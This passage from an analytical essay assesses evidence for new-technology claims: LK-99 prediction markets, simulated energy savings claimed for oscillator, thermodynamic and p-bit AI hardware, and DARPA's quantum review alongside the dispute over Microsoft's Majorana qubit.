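Prediction markets offer a quicker test. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price is a running estimate of the event's probability. In 2023, traders had an unusual chance to bet on a physical effect with no accepted mechanism.

On 22 July that year, researchers in South Korea posted papers claiming that LK-99, a lead compound with added copper, was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, and every confirmed one needs deep cooling or very high pressure. The researchers offered an explanation, but few physicists accepted it. The lack of an accepted explanation did not refute the claim, since physicists still disagree about why the high-temperature superconductors discovered in 1986 work.

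People were soon betting on whether other laboratories would reproduce the result, on sites such as Manifold, which uses play money, and Polymarket, which uses real money. Traders were sceptical at first. Prices jumped at the start of August after two pieces of news. Sinéad Griffin, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, posted a calculation showing that LK-99 could have an electronic structure often seen in superconductors. A team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China posted a video of a speck of the material partly levitating over a magnet.

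Neither the electronic structure nor the partial levitation was strong evidence that LK-99 was a superconductor. Many materials with that structure do not superconduct, and ordinary magnetism can make a speck tilt and partly lift. Suppose a trader began at 20% and thought the two items together were three times as likely if LK-99 was a superconductor as if it was not. The trader's estimate should have risen to 43%, a large increase given that neither item addressed the central question of electrical resistance.

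Prices fell over the next week or so as more laboratories reported their measurements. A team in Beijing found that its samples were magnetic in the ordinary way. Others traced the drop in resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity that changes its structure at about 104°C, close to the temperature where the Korean team had seen the drop. By the middle of August, a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart had grown pure crystals of LK-99 and found that they were insulators. If our trader, who was at 43%, thought these results were 20 times as likely with a false claim as with a true one, the estimate would have fallen to under 4%.

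The episode took less than four weeks, mainly because the claim was easy to test. The Korean team had published a recipe, the ingredients were common, and a laboratory with a furnace could make a sample in a few days. Traders did not need to understand superconductivity to follow the results. In a market on Unconventional AI's thousandfold saving, traders would have much less evidence, because no outside laboratory can make the company's chip. The market price would depend on whatever measurements the company chose to release.

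## Simulated and prototype demonstrations of new AI hardware

Outsiders have no oscillator chip to test, so they have to judge Unconventional AI by its simulation. Other developers of unusual AI hardware have a simulation or a small prototype, and a projection of what the full machine would save. How well the simulation or prototype supports that projection depends on which quantities the developers measured, which they simulated and which they assumed.

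### How Un-0 makes an image

An oscillator is anything that repeats a cycle, such as a metronome, and its phase is the point it has reached in the cycle, expressed as an angle. Two metronomes on one table nudge each other through the tabletop and can fall into step or into exact opposition. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) uses this example to explain the Kuramoto equation, which governs the model:

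dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, ωᵢ is its natural rate (how fast it would turn on its own), and Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on it. If K is positive, an oscillator speeds up when its partner is slightly ahead and slows down when its partner is slightly behind, so the two draw together. If K is negative, they push each other half a turn apart. Two oscillators that pull on each other with equal strength K lock together only if their natural rates differ by no more than 2K.

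Un-0 starts with a large pool of oscillators at random phases. A smaller group, representing the requested image category, influences the pool through one-way couplings. The program simulates the oscillators for a fixed time, then records the pool's phases. A small conventional neural network, called a decoder, turns these phases into pixels. Each random start gives a different image of the same category. The company trained the model by adjusting the couplings and the oscillators' natural rates until the images resembled real ones.

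Unconventional AI used two public datasets of small images, CIFAR-10 (ten categories at 32 × 32 pixels) and a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet (more than 1.2 million pictures). *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (Deutscher, 2026) describes six models with between 1,024 and 16,384 simulated oscillators. The usual measure of their quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower scores are better. The scores below are from Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*. The last column counts one coupling in each direction for every pair of oscillators in the pool.

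| Oscillators | Dataset | FID | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | CIFAR-10 | 11.01 | 1 million |
| 4,096 | CIFAR-10 | 8.76 | 17 million |
| 6,656 | ImageNet 64 × 64 | 8.41 | 44 million |
| 16,384 | ImageNet 64 × 64 | 6.74 | 268 million |

Digital models beat these scores years ago. A diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step, scored 3.17 on CIFAR-10 in 2020, and one from OpenAI scored 2.07 on ImageNet at 64 × 64 in 2021. Unconventional AI claims only that Un-0 matches several established methods as they performed when they first appeared, and concedes that conventional generators are still better. The Next Web went beyond this claim by comparing Un-0's results with those of Stable Diffusion, which draws what a written prompt describes, typically at 512 × 512 pixels, or 64 times as many pixels as Un-0's largest images have.

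### What the simulation tested

Un-0 was a test that could have failed, because it wasn't obvious in advance that oscillators could produce recognisable photographs of volcanoes and jellyfish. A digital designer can make a neural network more flexible by adding layers, but the physics of an oscillator fixes the form of its equation. *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (Wang, 2026) examined how much this restricts a model. In small tests, such as turning one cloud of points into another, several kinds of simulated analog hardware fitted the target less well than ordinary neural networks did. Wang wrote the paper with Sara Achour, a Stanford computer scientist who also co-founded Unconventional AI.

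The decoder makes this result harder to interpret because a neural network can make images without any oscillators. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation*, measured the decoder's contribution in a similar system of their own. With 4,096 oscillators and trained couplings, it scored 5.41 on CIFAR-10, where lower is better. When they left the couplings at random values and trained the rest, it scored 10.02. When they removed the oscillators and gave the decoder random numbers plus a signal for the category, it scored 10.14. The oscillators therefore improved the images a great deal when their couplings were trained, but added almost nothing otherwise.

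The decoder's score of 10.14 is also better than the 11.16 that Sun and colleagues list for the smallest Un-0, and not far behind the 8.86 they list for the 4,096-oscillator version. (These scores use a variant called clean-FID, so they differ slightly from the ones in the table.) The comparison shows that a fairly small digital network can reach this level of image quality by itself. It doesn't show that the decoder accounts for most of Un-0's image quality, because Sun and colleagues trained their models differently and used a much larger decoder than the smallest Un-0's.

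Unconventional AI also claims in its announcement that Un-0 "validates" that AI "can run more efficiently on physical substrates". The simulation cannot support that claim because the Kuramoto equation has no term for energy.

The simulation also leaves out most of the difficulties of analog chips. Manufactured oscillators differ slightly from one another, their rates change with temperature, and noise disturbs their phases. Connecting them may be harder still. Each oscillator in the largest Un-0 is coupled to all 16,383 others, and a chip would need physical paths for all these couplings. Wang found that practical hardware needs sparse connections and couplings with only a few bits of precision. Un-0 therefore shows that a densely connected set of ideal oscillators can make images. A manufacturable chip would probably use a sparser and less exact version, whose images might not match that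 quality.

Engineers can get closer to a real chip by simulating the circuit itself. Sun and colleagues projected their energy figures from a simulation of individual transistors that accounted for the circuit's physical layout. Their design uses Ising spins, which behave like small magnets that pull their neighbours up or down. In the simulation, the 4,096-spin core draws at least 1.37 watts and settles within 80.8 nanoseconds. Multiplying the two gives about 111 billionths of a joule per image. This is much better evidence on energy than Un-0 provides, because another engineer can check the circuit, although a manufactured chip can still perform worse than its simulation.

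Wang estimates that an oscillator core uses 23 microjoules (millionths of a joule) per image. That is roughly 200 times the figure from Sun and colleagues, even though Wang used simpler images, greyscale pictures of digits and clothing. The circuits are different, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but "analog hardware" is too broad a category to have a single expected saving.

Unconventional AI had said it would soon release schematics for a physical chip. On 26 October 2026 it announced that it was buying NeuReality, an Israeli chip startup, to speed up product development (Nellis, 2026, *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*, Reuters). NeuReality's existing chips manage the flow of data to AI processors, so the purchase may help with the hardware around an oscillator core. Unconventional AI does not appear to have announced an oscillator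 chip since.

### Thermodynamic computing

In January 2026 Stephen Whitelam, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, published a design for a thermodynamic computer that makes images from the thermal noise in its circuits. It rests on the Langevin equation, which physicists have used since 1908 to describe things that heat pushes around:

dx/dt = −μ ∂V/∂x + √(2μkT) η

Here x is the state of one circuit, such as a voltage, and V is the system's energy, which depends on how strongly the circuits are coupled. The first term moves x towards lower energy at a rate set by μ. The second adds random kicks η, which grow stronger with the temperature T. If someone adds noise to a picture in steps until it is unrecognisable, the equation gives the probability of each step. Whitelam worked out which couplings would make the reverse steps likely, so that the circuits would turn noise into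 a picture.

Live Science's *'Thermodynamic computer' can mimic AI neural networks* describes how Whitelam generated images of the digits 0, 1 and 2 in a numerical simulation, although it opens by saying that scientists have "built" a thermodynamic computer. The physical circuits in the article belong to Normal Computing, the startup that later made the CN101 chip, and they solved linear algebra problems.

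Some coverage of Whitelam's work with Corneel Casert has put the possible energy saving at a factor of ten billion. A saving that large could apply only to the noisy circuits. Setting the couplings and reading the result would still require ordinary electronics, whose energy use is many orders of magnitude above that of thermal noise.

Extropic, a US startup, has gone further towards building hardware. Its basic component is the p-bit, a circuit that uses the thermal noise in ordinary transistors to flip between 0 and 1 with a probability the user can set. The company announced its first p-bit chip, X0, in 2025 and has since shipped dozens of desktop machines containing it. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) describes the next chip, Z1, which has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 neighbours. Extropic has sent the finished Z1 design for manufacture ("taped out" the chip) and plans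 to give users early access in 2027. It promises up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of graphics processors (GPUs), the usual AI chips, on suitable work. The company also has a $75 million letter of intent from the US Department of Commerce (Extropic, 2026).

At least one group besides Extropic has working p-bits. UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a machine that links 18 chips. This shows that researchers can build p-bits in large numbers, but it doesn't show that p-bits save energy on useful AI work.

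Extropic runs neural networks on p-bits by averaging repeated readings. A p-bit's average value is an S-shaped function of the weighted sum of its neighbours' values, much like the output of a simple artificial neuron. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many readings and about four times as much energy. Going from 4 bits to 8 would multiply the energy by about 256. Modern AI tolerates low precision, which helps Extropic, but an efficiency figure for p-bits means little unless the precision is also given.

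The demonstrations rest on quite different evidence:

| Demonstration | Simulated | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Un-0 | Oscillators | Quality of the resulting images | The thousandfold energy saving |
| Whitelam's image generator | Noisy circuits | No hardware | Circuits that follow the equation, with cheap control and readout |
| Sun and colleagues | Transistors and wiring of the core | Energy use of digital rivals on a GPU | That a finished chip would match the simulation |
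| Extropic's language model on Z1 | The model's behaviour | Similar p-bits on X0 | Energy use of Z1 and its helper chip |

### From one component to a whole machine

Even if the energy figure for a new component is correct, the machine around it usually improves by much less. Suppose the component takes over work that used a fraction f of the old machine's energy, and does it s times more efficiently. The whole machine then improves by a factor of

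1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If f is 90% and s is 1,000, the machine still uses 10% of the original total for the unchanged parts and 0.09% for the new component, so the gain is 9.9-fold. Engineers call this formula Amdahl's law when they apply it to speed.

| Share of energy the new component replaces | Whole-machine gain if the component is 100 times better | 1,000 times better | Ten billion times better |
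|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If a new component replaces the part of a machine that uses 90% of its energy, making that part ten billion times more efficient saves hardly more energy than making it a hundred times more efficient. For the whole machine to become a thousand times more efficient, the component must replace at least 99.9% of the old energy use, however efficient it is. This calculation also overstates the gain, because it leaves out any energy use the component adds. An analog core, for example, needs converters to turn digital numbers into voltages and back, and these use energy too.

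Extropic's *Z1T* (2026), an unusually detailed example, describes a family of small language models that divide their work between Z1 and an FPGA, a digital chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. The table below compares their energy use with that of NVIDIA's H100 running at 10% of its peak rate. Extropic excluded the readout, the last step, in which the model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, but says that including it would bring its own system to about 136.4 microjoules. The bottom row adds the same readout energy to the H100, for illustration only.

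| What the comparison includes | Extropic's system, microjoules per token | H100, microjoules per token | Extropic's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 only | 0.0087 | 40.9 | about 4,680 times |
| Z1 and FPGA, without readout | 0.295 | 40.9 | about 139 times |
| Everything, if readout costs both the same | 136.4 | 177 | 1.3 times |

A better readout chip that cut the readout's energy use to 10 microjoules on both sides of the comparison would raise Extropic's advantage to about fivefold. The readout also accounts for an unusually large share of the work here because the model has only four layers, and that share would be smaller in a large model. Still, the advantage of Z1 by itself is a poor guide to this model's total electricity use.

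The 139-fold figure depends on several other choices. Extropic notes that large language models typically reach about 40% of a GPU's peak rate, and at 50% its advantage falls to 28-fold. Its estimate also leaves out the energy for moving data between Z1 and the FPGA, which is surprising because Extropic's *Thermodynamic computing from zero to one* argues that communication uses most of the energy in today's processors. Another choice favours the H100. Extropic's figure of 0.177 trillionths of a joule per H100 operation matches the chip's power divided by its fastest advertised 8-bit rate, though Extropic labels it 32-bit. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, each H100 operation would use about four times as much energy.

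The comparison also runs networks of the same dimensions on both machines. Each output in the Z1 version depends on only four inputs, while the H100 runs the fully connected equivalent and so does far more arithmetic. Extropic reasonably points out that GPUs are bad at taking advantage of missing connections. But someone using an H100 would choose the smallest conventional model that produces equally good text, and that model could be much smaller than the one in the comparison.

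Extropic's energy and speed figures are also hard to reconcile. It expects one token to take 58.8 microseconds and assumes that the FPGA draws 1.5 watts even when idle. Idle power alone would then use 88 microjoules in that time, about 300 times the energy estimate for the whole token. The two figures are consistent only if about 300 tokens share the FPGA at once. Most of the 58.8 microseconds is also spent on coordination by the FPGA, so the token would still take 42.8 microseconds even if Z1 took none.

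Extropic acknowledges that the FPGA uses more than 95% of the energy Extropic counted, and says a chip designed for such models could approach a thousandfold gain. By its figures, that would require cutting the FPGA's energy use about ninefold, with the readout's energy still excluded. A ninefold cut is an ordinary engineering target, and Extropic deserves credit for publishing enough detail for others to calculate it.

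The decoder plays the same role in the image generator that Sun and colleagues designed. The core uses 0.11 microjoules per image, but the full machine uses 5.9, even with a specialised low-energy chip for the decoder. The core thus accounts for only about 2% of the total, so reducing its energy use further would save little. If the decoder runs on a GPU, the total rises to the scale of millijoules (thousandths of a joule). Yet the decoder contains only about 6% of the model's parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The share of parameters that a new device handles is therefore a poor guide to the energy it will save. The complete machine would still use less energy than the digital generators that Sun and colleagues tested, so the idea may be worth pursuing even though most of the core's advantage disappears.

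Memory can add just as much overhead. When a user asks Un-0 for a different category of image, the chip would have to rewrite the couplings between the control group and the pool. Sun and colleagues avoid this by keeping all the couplings fixed and changing one input per oscillator or spin, 4,096 numbers in all. Large language models are a harder case. TetraMem, another startup, stores a model's parameters in resistive memory and computes inside the same cells. Peddie (2026) reports in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* that the company's latest design holds up to 64 million 4-bit parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would need more than 15,000 such chips, or would have to keep fetching parameters from external memory, which computing in memory is supposed to avoid. TetraMem is aiming at audio, vision and small language models, where this is less of a problem.

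TetraMem's promises are also more modest. Its previous chip passed tests in silicon, and the company has taped out a new one with a target of 50 to 80 trillion operations per second per watt. If those are 4-bit operations, the new chip would be roughly four to six times as efficient as a Rubin site, far less than a thousand times.

### New hardware and new models

Developers can fairly answer some of this by pointing out that today's AI models were developed on GPUs. Designers kept the ideas that GPUs run well, so an unfamiliar machine will look bad if it has to imitate GPUs. Extropic expects its hardware to lead to a new kind of model and presents Z1T as a first step, on a chip it designed before it had such models in mind.

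Wang's experiments support this. A common way to train image generators specifies the path from noise to picture at every moment. Simulated oscillators trained this way failed to reach the target because their physics could not follow the prescribed paths. They did much better when Wang scored them only on where they ended up, which let them take other paths. Letting the couplings change a few times during the run halved the error in one test, and adding hidden oscillators that never appear in the output cut it by more than half in another. These are small changes to the model that make better use of the same physics.

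Image quality on simulated oscillators has also improved quickly. Two months after Un-0 appeared, Sun and colleagues reported a 4,096-oscillator model that improved the CIFAR-10 score from Un-0's 8.86 at the same size to 5.37, with little more than half as many parameters. The improvement was smaller with fewer oscillators, from 9.38 to 8.26 at 2,048 and from 11.16 to 10.86 at 1,024. One would expect such quick progress if researchers had only just begun to look for suitable models.

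But a developer can use the same reply to excuse any disappointing chip, because no measurement could disprove the claim that the right model hasn't come along yet. An investor should give the argument weight when somebody shows a new model doing better on the same hardware, as Wang did, and very little when nobody has demonstrated such a model. New models also don't reduce the fixed overhead of conversion and communication unless they need less of both.

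The first transistors were noisy, fragile and hard to make alike, and vacuum tubes outperformed them in most uses for years, a history that supporters of new hardware sometimes cite. But the transistor that John Bardeen and Walter Brattain demonstrated at Bell Labs in December 1947 was a physical device that amplified speech without the heated filament that made tubes waste power, so their colleagues could measure its main advantage. X0 is somewhat comparable to that device, but Un-0 isn't, because nobody has measured the property that is supposed to make oscillators worthwhile.

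Comparing a weak early demonstration with the early days of a technology that later succeeded leaves out the technologies that failed. For example, IBM worked for more than a decade on computers made from superconducting switches before ending the programme in 1983. The switches were fast and used very little energy, but they also looked poor in some respects at first. Weak early results are common among both technologies that succeed and those that fail, so they hardly change the odds that a new technology will succeed.

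### Measurements that would support a projection

Extropic's Z1 should allow the earliest proper test of the company's energy estimate for its p-bits. Extropic expects each p-bit to use 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per reading. With all 269,568 running at 50 million readings a second, the p-bits should draw about 0.18 watts, below the one watt Extropic states for the chip. Anyone with a Z1 board and access to its power lines could check this in an afternoon. A result near 0.18 watts would confirm the estimate, while several watts would undermine every projection based on it.

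The developer should next measure the electricity drawn at the plug to produce a finished answer, including what the FPGA, the links between chips and the readout use, and what the machine draws while idle. For an image generator, the total must also include the decoder. The developer should also measure the energy needed to load a new model and state how many answers that energy is spread over.

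Choosing the digital baseline is harder, and it can change the result more than any improvement to the chip. The baseline should be the most efficient conventional model that gives output of the same quality, running on a current GPU with enough simultaneous requests to keep it busy. For an oscillator machine that scores about 10 on CIFAR-10, the baseline might be just a decoder like the one that scored 10.14 without oscillators. The oscillator machine needs a decoder anyway, so it could save almost nothing at that quality, however efficient its core. A large saving would be possible only if it produced better images.

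Unconventional AI could start with a chip of 1,024 oscillators, the size of its smallest model. The simulation predicts an FID of about 11 on CIFAR-10, and the company could publish its energy prediction before the chip comes back from the factory. Several chips from the same batch would need to reach a similar score with the same couplings, because training each copy separately would make a product much more expensive. A second chip with 4,096 oscillators would then show investors how energy grows with size. It would have 16 times as many couplings. If it also uses 16 times as much energy per image, the company will need a sparser design to approach the size of today's AI models.

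## Independent review: DARPA's quantum programme and Microsoft's disputed qubit

Even if Unconventional AI ran all of these tests, it would still decide which results to publish. Investors would learn more if outsiders with no stake in the company inspected the design and tested the chips. Nobody appears to have done this for oscillator computers, but the US defence agency DARPA has been doing it for quantum computers since 2023.

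Quantum computing provides an unusually well-documented case of outsiders testing roadmaps for a new kind of computer. It is a separate technology from present AI hardware, and progress in one is little evidence about the other. Microsoft, one of the companies that have gone furthest in DARPA's review, is also in a public dispute over whether it has ever observed the physical effect its machine needs.

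### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until measured. For some problems, such as simulating molecules, this should let it reach an answer in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. But heat and stray radiation easily disturb qubits, so most designs combine many unreliable qubits into one reliable one and correct errors as they occur. A fault-tolerant machine can keep correcting errors well enough to complete a long calculation.

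DARPA set up one programme to assess whether a very powerful quantum computer would be useful to industry, and a pilot to assess whether anybody's near-term effort to build one could succeed (DARPA, 2024). The pilot began in January 2023, and in July 2024 DARPA expanded it into the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI). QBI aims to determine whether any approach can reach "utility scale" by 2033, meaning that the computer's results are worth more than the machine costs. DARPA generally measures that value in dollars (*Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)*, 2025). Utility scale is a better pass mark than a number of qubits, because a company can always add qubits that are too unreliable to use.

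The table shows which companies DARPA listed at each stage on 8 October 2026 and the most that one company can receive for that stage.

| Stage | What DARPA asks for | Maximum award | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A concept with a plausible path to a working machine | $1 million | Google Quantum AI, Quandela |
| B | A research plan, its risks, and the prototypes that would reduce them | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
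| C | Verification that the machine can be built as designed and will work | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

Stage A lasts about six months and Stage B a year. *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Micah Stoutimore, who manages the programme, as saying that Stage C "is where we begin moving from plans to proof". The reviewers therefore mostly judge plans in the first two stages before testing machines in Stage C. IonQ's agreement runs through 2029, and *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage* (Edwards, 2026) reports that DARPA's team will test several generations of the company's computers against its roadmap. IBM (2026) expects independent experts to measure its hardware, systems engineering and architecture. The company doesn't plan to deliver its first fault-tolerant computer, the most important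 machine for DARPA to test, until 2029.

The stages aren't a ranking. Google has one of the strongest research groups in the field but is in Stage A, which it joined only in September 2025. A company missing from DARPA's list may have failed, withdrawn or still be negotiating, because DARPA removes each company when it completes a stage and puts it back only after awarding the next contract.

A pass means less when more companies get one. Washington Technology's *11 companies move to second stage of DARPA’s Quantum Benchmarking Initiative* (2025) counts 15 companies in Stage A and 11 in Stage B. If the 15 had an average chance of success of 10%, the average among the 11 would be at most 10% × 15/11, or about 14%, even if the reviewers rejected no company that would have succeeded. Reaching Stage C is more informative, because only four of these companies had done so by October 2026. Their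 average chance could be as high as 37.5%, although that maximum will fall if any of the seven still in Stage B join them.

DARPA argues that the obstacles differ between technologies and between companies, so at least one company is more likely than not to build a useful quantum computer by 2033. If the six companies in Stage C were independent, an 11% chance for each would give a better-than-even chance that at least one succeeds, so DARPA can be optimistic about the field while doubting every company in it. In March 2026 Stoutimore said that success by somebody "now seems likely" but that it was unclear which team would succeed (The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Expands Quest to Separate Hype From Reality*). DARPA's programme page gives no calculation for this judgement, and the companies aren't entirely independent. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft will supply Atom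 Computing with error-correction codes and help with algorithms.

### Why Microsoft's qubit needs a Majorana state

The other five companies in Stage C use atoms, ions, light, electron spins or ordinary superconducting circuits, all of which physicists already know how to make and control. Microsoft is trying to build a topological qubit, which should make far fewer errors to begin with and so need less correction. Its design depends on a state of matter that is much harder to produce and even to recognise.

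Electrons in a superconductor form pairs. If a wire holds an odd number of electrons, the one left over normally has to occupy a higher-energy state. The gap is the minimum extra energy this requires. Theory predicts that in the right kind of wire and magnetic field, the leftover electron can occupy a state split between the wire's two ends, which takes almost no extra energy. Each half of that state is a Majorana zero mode. The wire can then hold an even or an odd number of electrons at practically the same energy, and its parity (whether the number is even or odd) can store information. A disturbance at one end reaches only half of the state, which is not enough to reveal or change the parity.

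The two halves still overlap slightly in the middle of the wire, which gives the even and odd states slightly different energies. The difference is roughly

E = Δ × e^(−L/ξ)

Δ is the gap, L is the length of the wire and ξ is the distance over which each half spreads out. If the wire is ten times as long as ξ, the difference is about 1/22,000 of the gap. Without a gap there is no protection, because electrons need almost no energy to move into many other states.

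Microsoft's qubit has two such wires joined by a bridge to form an H on its side, with a Majorana mode at each of the four free ends. Researchers need two measurements to use it. The Z measurement reads the parity of one wire, and the X measurement reads the joint parity of two neighbouring ends, one from each wire. For each measurement, they connect the relevant ends to a quantum dot, a tiny island of electrons whose capacitance depends on the parity.

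Defects in a wire can also trap electrons at almost zero energy, creating what physicists call trivial states, which imitate the signals of a Majorana mode. Microsoft thinks it has ruled them out, which would put its qubit in the third grade of ignorance, an effect that somebody has shown but nobody can yet manufacture at scale. Its critics put it in the second, where nobody has shown the effect. Jason Zander, who runs Microsoft's quantum work, told reporters that Bell Labs invented the transistor without having to prove that electrons exist, but Microsoft "did have to prove that Majorana and that theory was actually real" (Scientific American's *Microsoft’s new quantum computer chip has a fundamental problem*).

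### From a retraction to a 2029 target

In 2018 researchers funded by Microsoft reported in *Nature* that they had found evidence of Majorana modes. They retracted the paper in 2021 and apologised for "insufficient scientific rigour", after other physicists pointed out that imperfections in the material could have produced the data.

Microsoft's remedy was an automated test, the topological gap protocol. Researchers vary the magnetic field and a voltage that controls the number of electrons in the wire. At each setting they measure how easily current enters each end and how much passes from one end to the other. The protocol flags settings where conductance at both ends peaks at zero voltage and the gap closes and then reopens, as theory predicts for a wire entering the topological state.

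On 19 February 2025, Microsoft's team published Z measurements in *Nature*, taken at settings the protocol had helped them choose. The same day, Microsoft (2025) announced its Majorana 1 chip and said it was on track to build a fault-tolerant prototype "in years, not decades" as part of DARPA's pilot. The paper supported much less than the announcement claimed. Rini reports in *Microsoft’s Claim of a Topological Qubit Faces Tough Questions* that *Nature*'s editors added a note saying the results were not evidence of topological modes. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre welcomed the work as a significant step, but put Microsoft's progress at "roughly one half of one qubit".

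Chetan Nayak, who leads the research, presented X measurements at a physics conference in Anaheim that March. The plot looked like noise, but Nayak said a statistical analysis revealed a signal switching between two values. Eun-Ah Kim of Cornell was not convinced. The clearer Z measurements persuaded Sankar Das Sarma of the University of Maryland, though he said "people of goodwill could disagree" (Science News' *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft’s new topological quantum chip*). Microsoft's researchers published both kinds of measurement in July and acknowledged that some non-topological systems could mimic the results, according to The Quantum Insider's *Microsoft Shows Distinct Parity Lifetimes in Topological Qubit Prototype* (2025).

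In June 2026 Microsoft announced Majorana 2, which uses lead instead of aluminium as the superconductor. Lead's superconducting gap is about four times as large, so stray energy is less likely to break up its electron pairs and flip the parity. *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device* (Microsoft Quantum, 2026) reports 324 intervals between flips and an average lifetime of 22 seconds. In *The Majorana 2 quantum processor*, Nayak describes the new qubits as 1,000 times more reliable than the old ones. He also halves the company's timeline for a scalable quantum computer, which is now due by 2029.

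The 22 seconds is a Z lifetime from one wire of one device. The preprint left X measurements on the new chip to future work. *Proposing one-sided tetrons as topological qubits for Majorana-based quantum computation*, by two outside theorists (Stanescu and Tewari, 2026), includes an unpublished figure and gives the lifetimes in this table.

| | Aluminium device | Lead device | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
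| Z lifetime | 12.4 milliseconds | about 20 seconds | about 1,600 times |
| X lifetime | 14.5 microseconds | about 180 microseconds | about 12 times |

Microsoft expects an operation to take about a microsecond. At these lifetimes, the chance of a flip during one operation is about one in 20 million for Z but one in 180 for X. A calculation needs both, so the qubit as a whole is much closer to 12 times more reliable than to 1,000 times. Similarly, the unimproved parts of Extropic's language model used far more energy than the p-bits saved. However, Microsoft had said in its preprint only that the X lifetime could be more than ten times longer than in earlier devices, and the unpublished figure is consistent with that.

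Stanescu and Tewari think the X lifetime is short because disorder in the material makes the Majorana modes spread out until they overlap. They allow that Microsoft may have a topological state by some working definition, but say this may not be enough to bring any of the practical advantages. This matters to investors because Microsoft could win the scientific argument and still have an ordinary, error-prone qubit. Stanescu and Tewari propose joining four wires at one end instead of two in the middle. In their calculations, this reduces the unwanted energy difference about a hundredfold, but nobody has built the device.

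### Henry Legg's critique

On 24 June 2026, three weeks after the Majorana 2 announcement, *Nature* published a critique by Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, together with Microsoft's reply. *Nature*'s record identifies the paper he criticised as the one from February 2025, though Scientific American's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up* describes it as one that had come out earlier in June 2026. *Nature* received the critique on 27 March 2025, more than a year before Majorana 2. The June 2026 work was a preprint that *Nature* had not published.

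Legg, in *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*, examined the conductance data that Microsoft had used to choose where to measure parity. The 2025 paper contained only maps of the protocol's verdicts, but Microsoft had put the underlying data online. Legg made four main criticisms:

- Each device has adjustable barriers at its ends, and the protocol's verdict can depend on how they are set. In one device, the setting shown in the paper gave a gap in the region where the team read parity. Another setting, which the paper left out, gave no gap in the same region.
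- The code contained two errors. It highlighted only the largest region that passed the test, and it paired positive and negative voltages by their position in a list, although the list ran from −66.18 to +63.64 microvolts and so was not symmetrical. Correcting both revealed further regions that passed, which nobody had explored. In one device, the team had read parity in a small secondary region and missed the larger ones.
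- One of *Nature*'s referees had asked whether there were other regions where the experiment didn't work. The team answered that it had investigated the only region that passed within the range it explored.
- The raw data appear to show many low-energy states, signs of accidental quantum dots and no clear gap. Legg concludes that physicists should consider non-topological explanations for the parity signal.

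In its reply, Microsoft concedes what it calls a minor bug. Correcting it moved the estimated gap by less than 5 microelectronvolts at more than 96% of the points on the maps, and the region where the team read parity still passed the protocol. Good aluminium devices had gaps of about 30 microelectronvolts, so a shift of 5 is not trivial, but it would not normally close the gap. Microsoft also argues that Legg examined the wrong evidence. Its researchers used the protocol only as a tuning tool, and they base their conclusion on the capacitance signal. They argue that this signal would wash out in a wire with no gap. It also vanished when they cut the measurement loop or lowered the magnetic field, as it should if it came from parity. They add that Legg has offered no other model that reproduces it.

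Microsoft has the stronger argument about the capacitance signal. Legg chose not to analyse it directly, and random switching from a stray defect would not obviously vanish in all the conditions where the signal should. Legg's case is stronger on how the team selected and reported its evidence. Microsoft defends its answer to the referee by saying that the other regions lay outside the range in which it had measured parity. On that reading the answer was true, but the referee could not have learned from it that other regions had passed and that nobody had tested them. Testing them could have given Microsoft's interpretation good support or counted against it.

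Even if Microsoft is right on all these points, that would establish only that the wire has a gap and that the team can read its parity. It would not establish that the state is topological, which the *Nature* paper never demonstrated. The critique is also relevant to Majorana 2, because Microsoft's researchers used the same protocol on wires made with lead. They have since added a second tuning method that directly measures the energy of the states at both ends, so Legg's objections to the protocol are not enough to dismiss the new results.

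For better evidence, Legg wants results from many devices, since a single one can show something remarkable by accident. Javad Shabani of New York University told Rini that he would need to see other kinds of experiment, such as bringing pairs of Majorana modes together and observing the outcome. The formula for the overlap suggests another test. Microsoft expects the X lifetime to rise with the inverse square of the energy difference, so lengthening the wire by one ξ should multiply the lifetime by e², or about seven. Measuring a series of devices that differed only in length would test this prediction. Trivial states at a few random defects would not be expected to follow that curve.

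### What a confidential pass is worth

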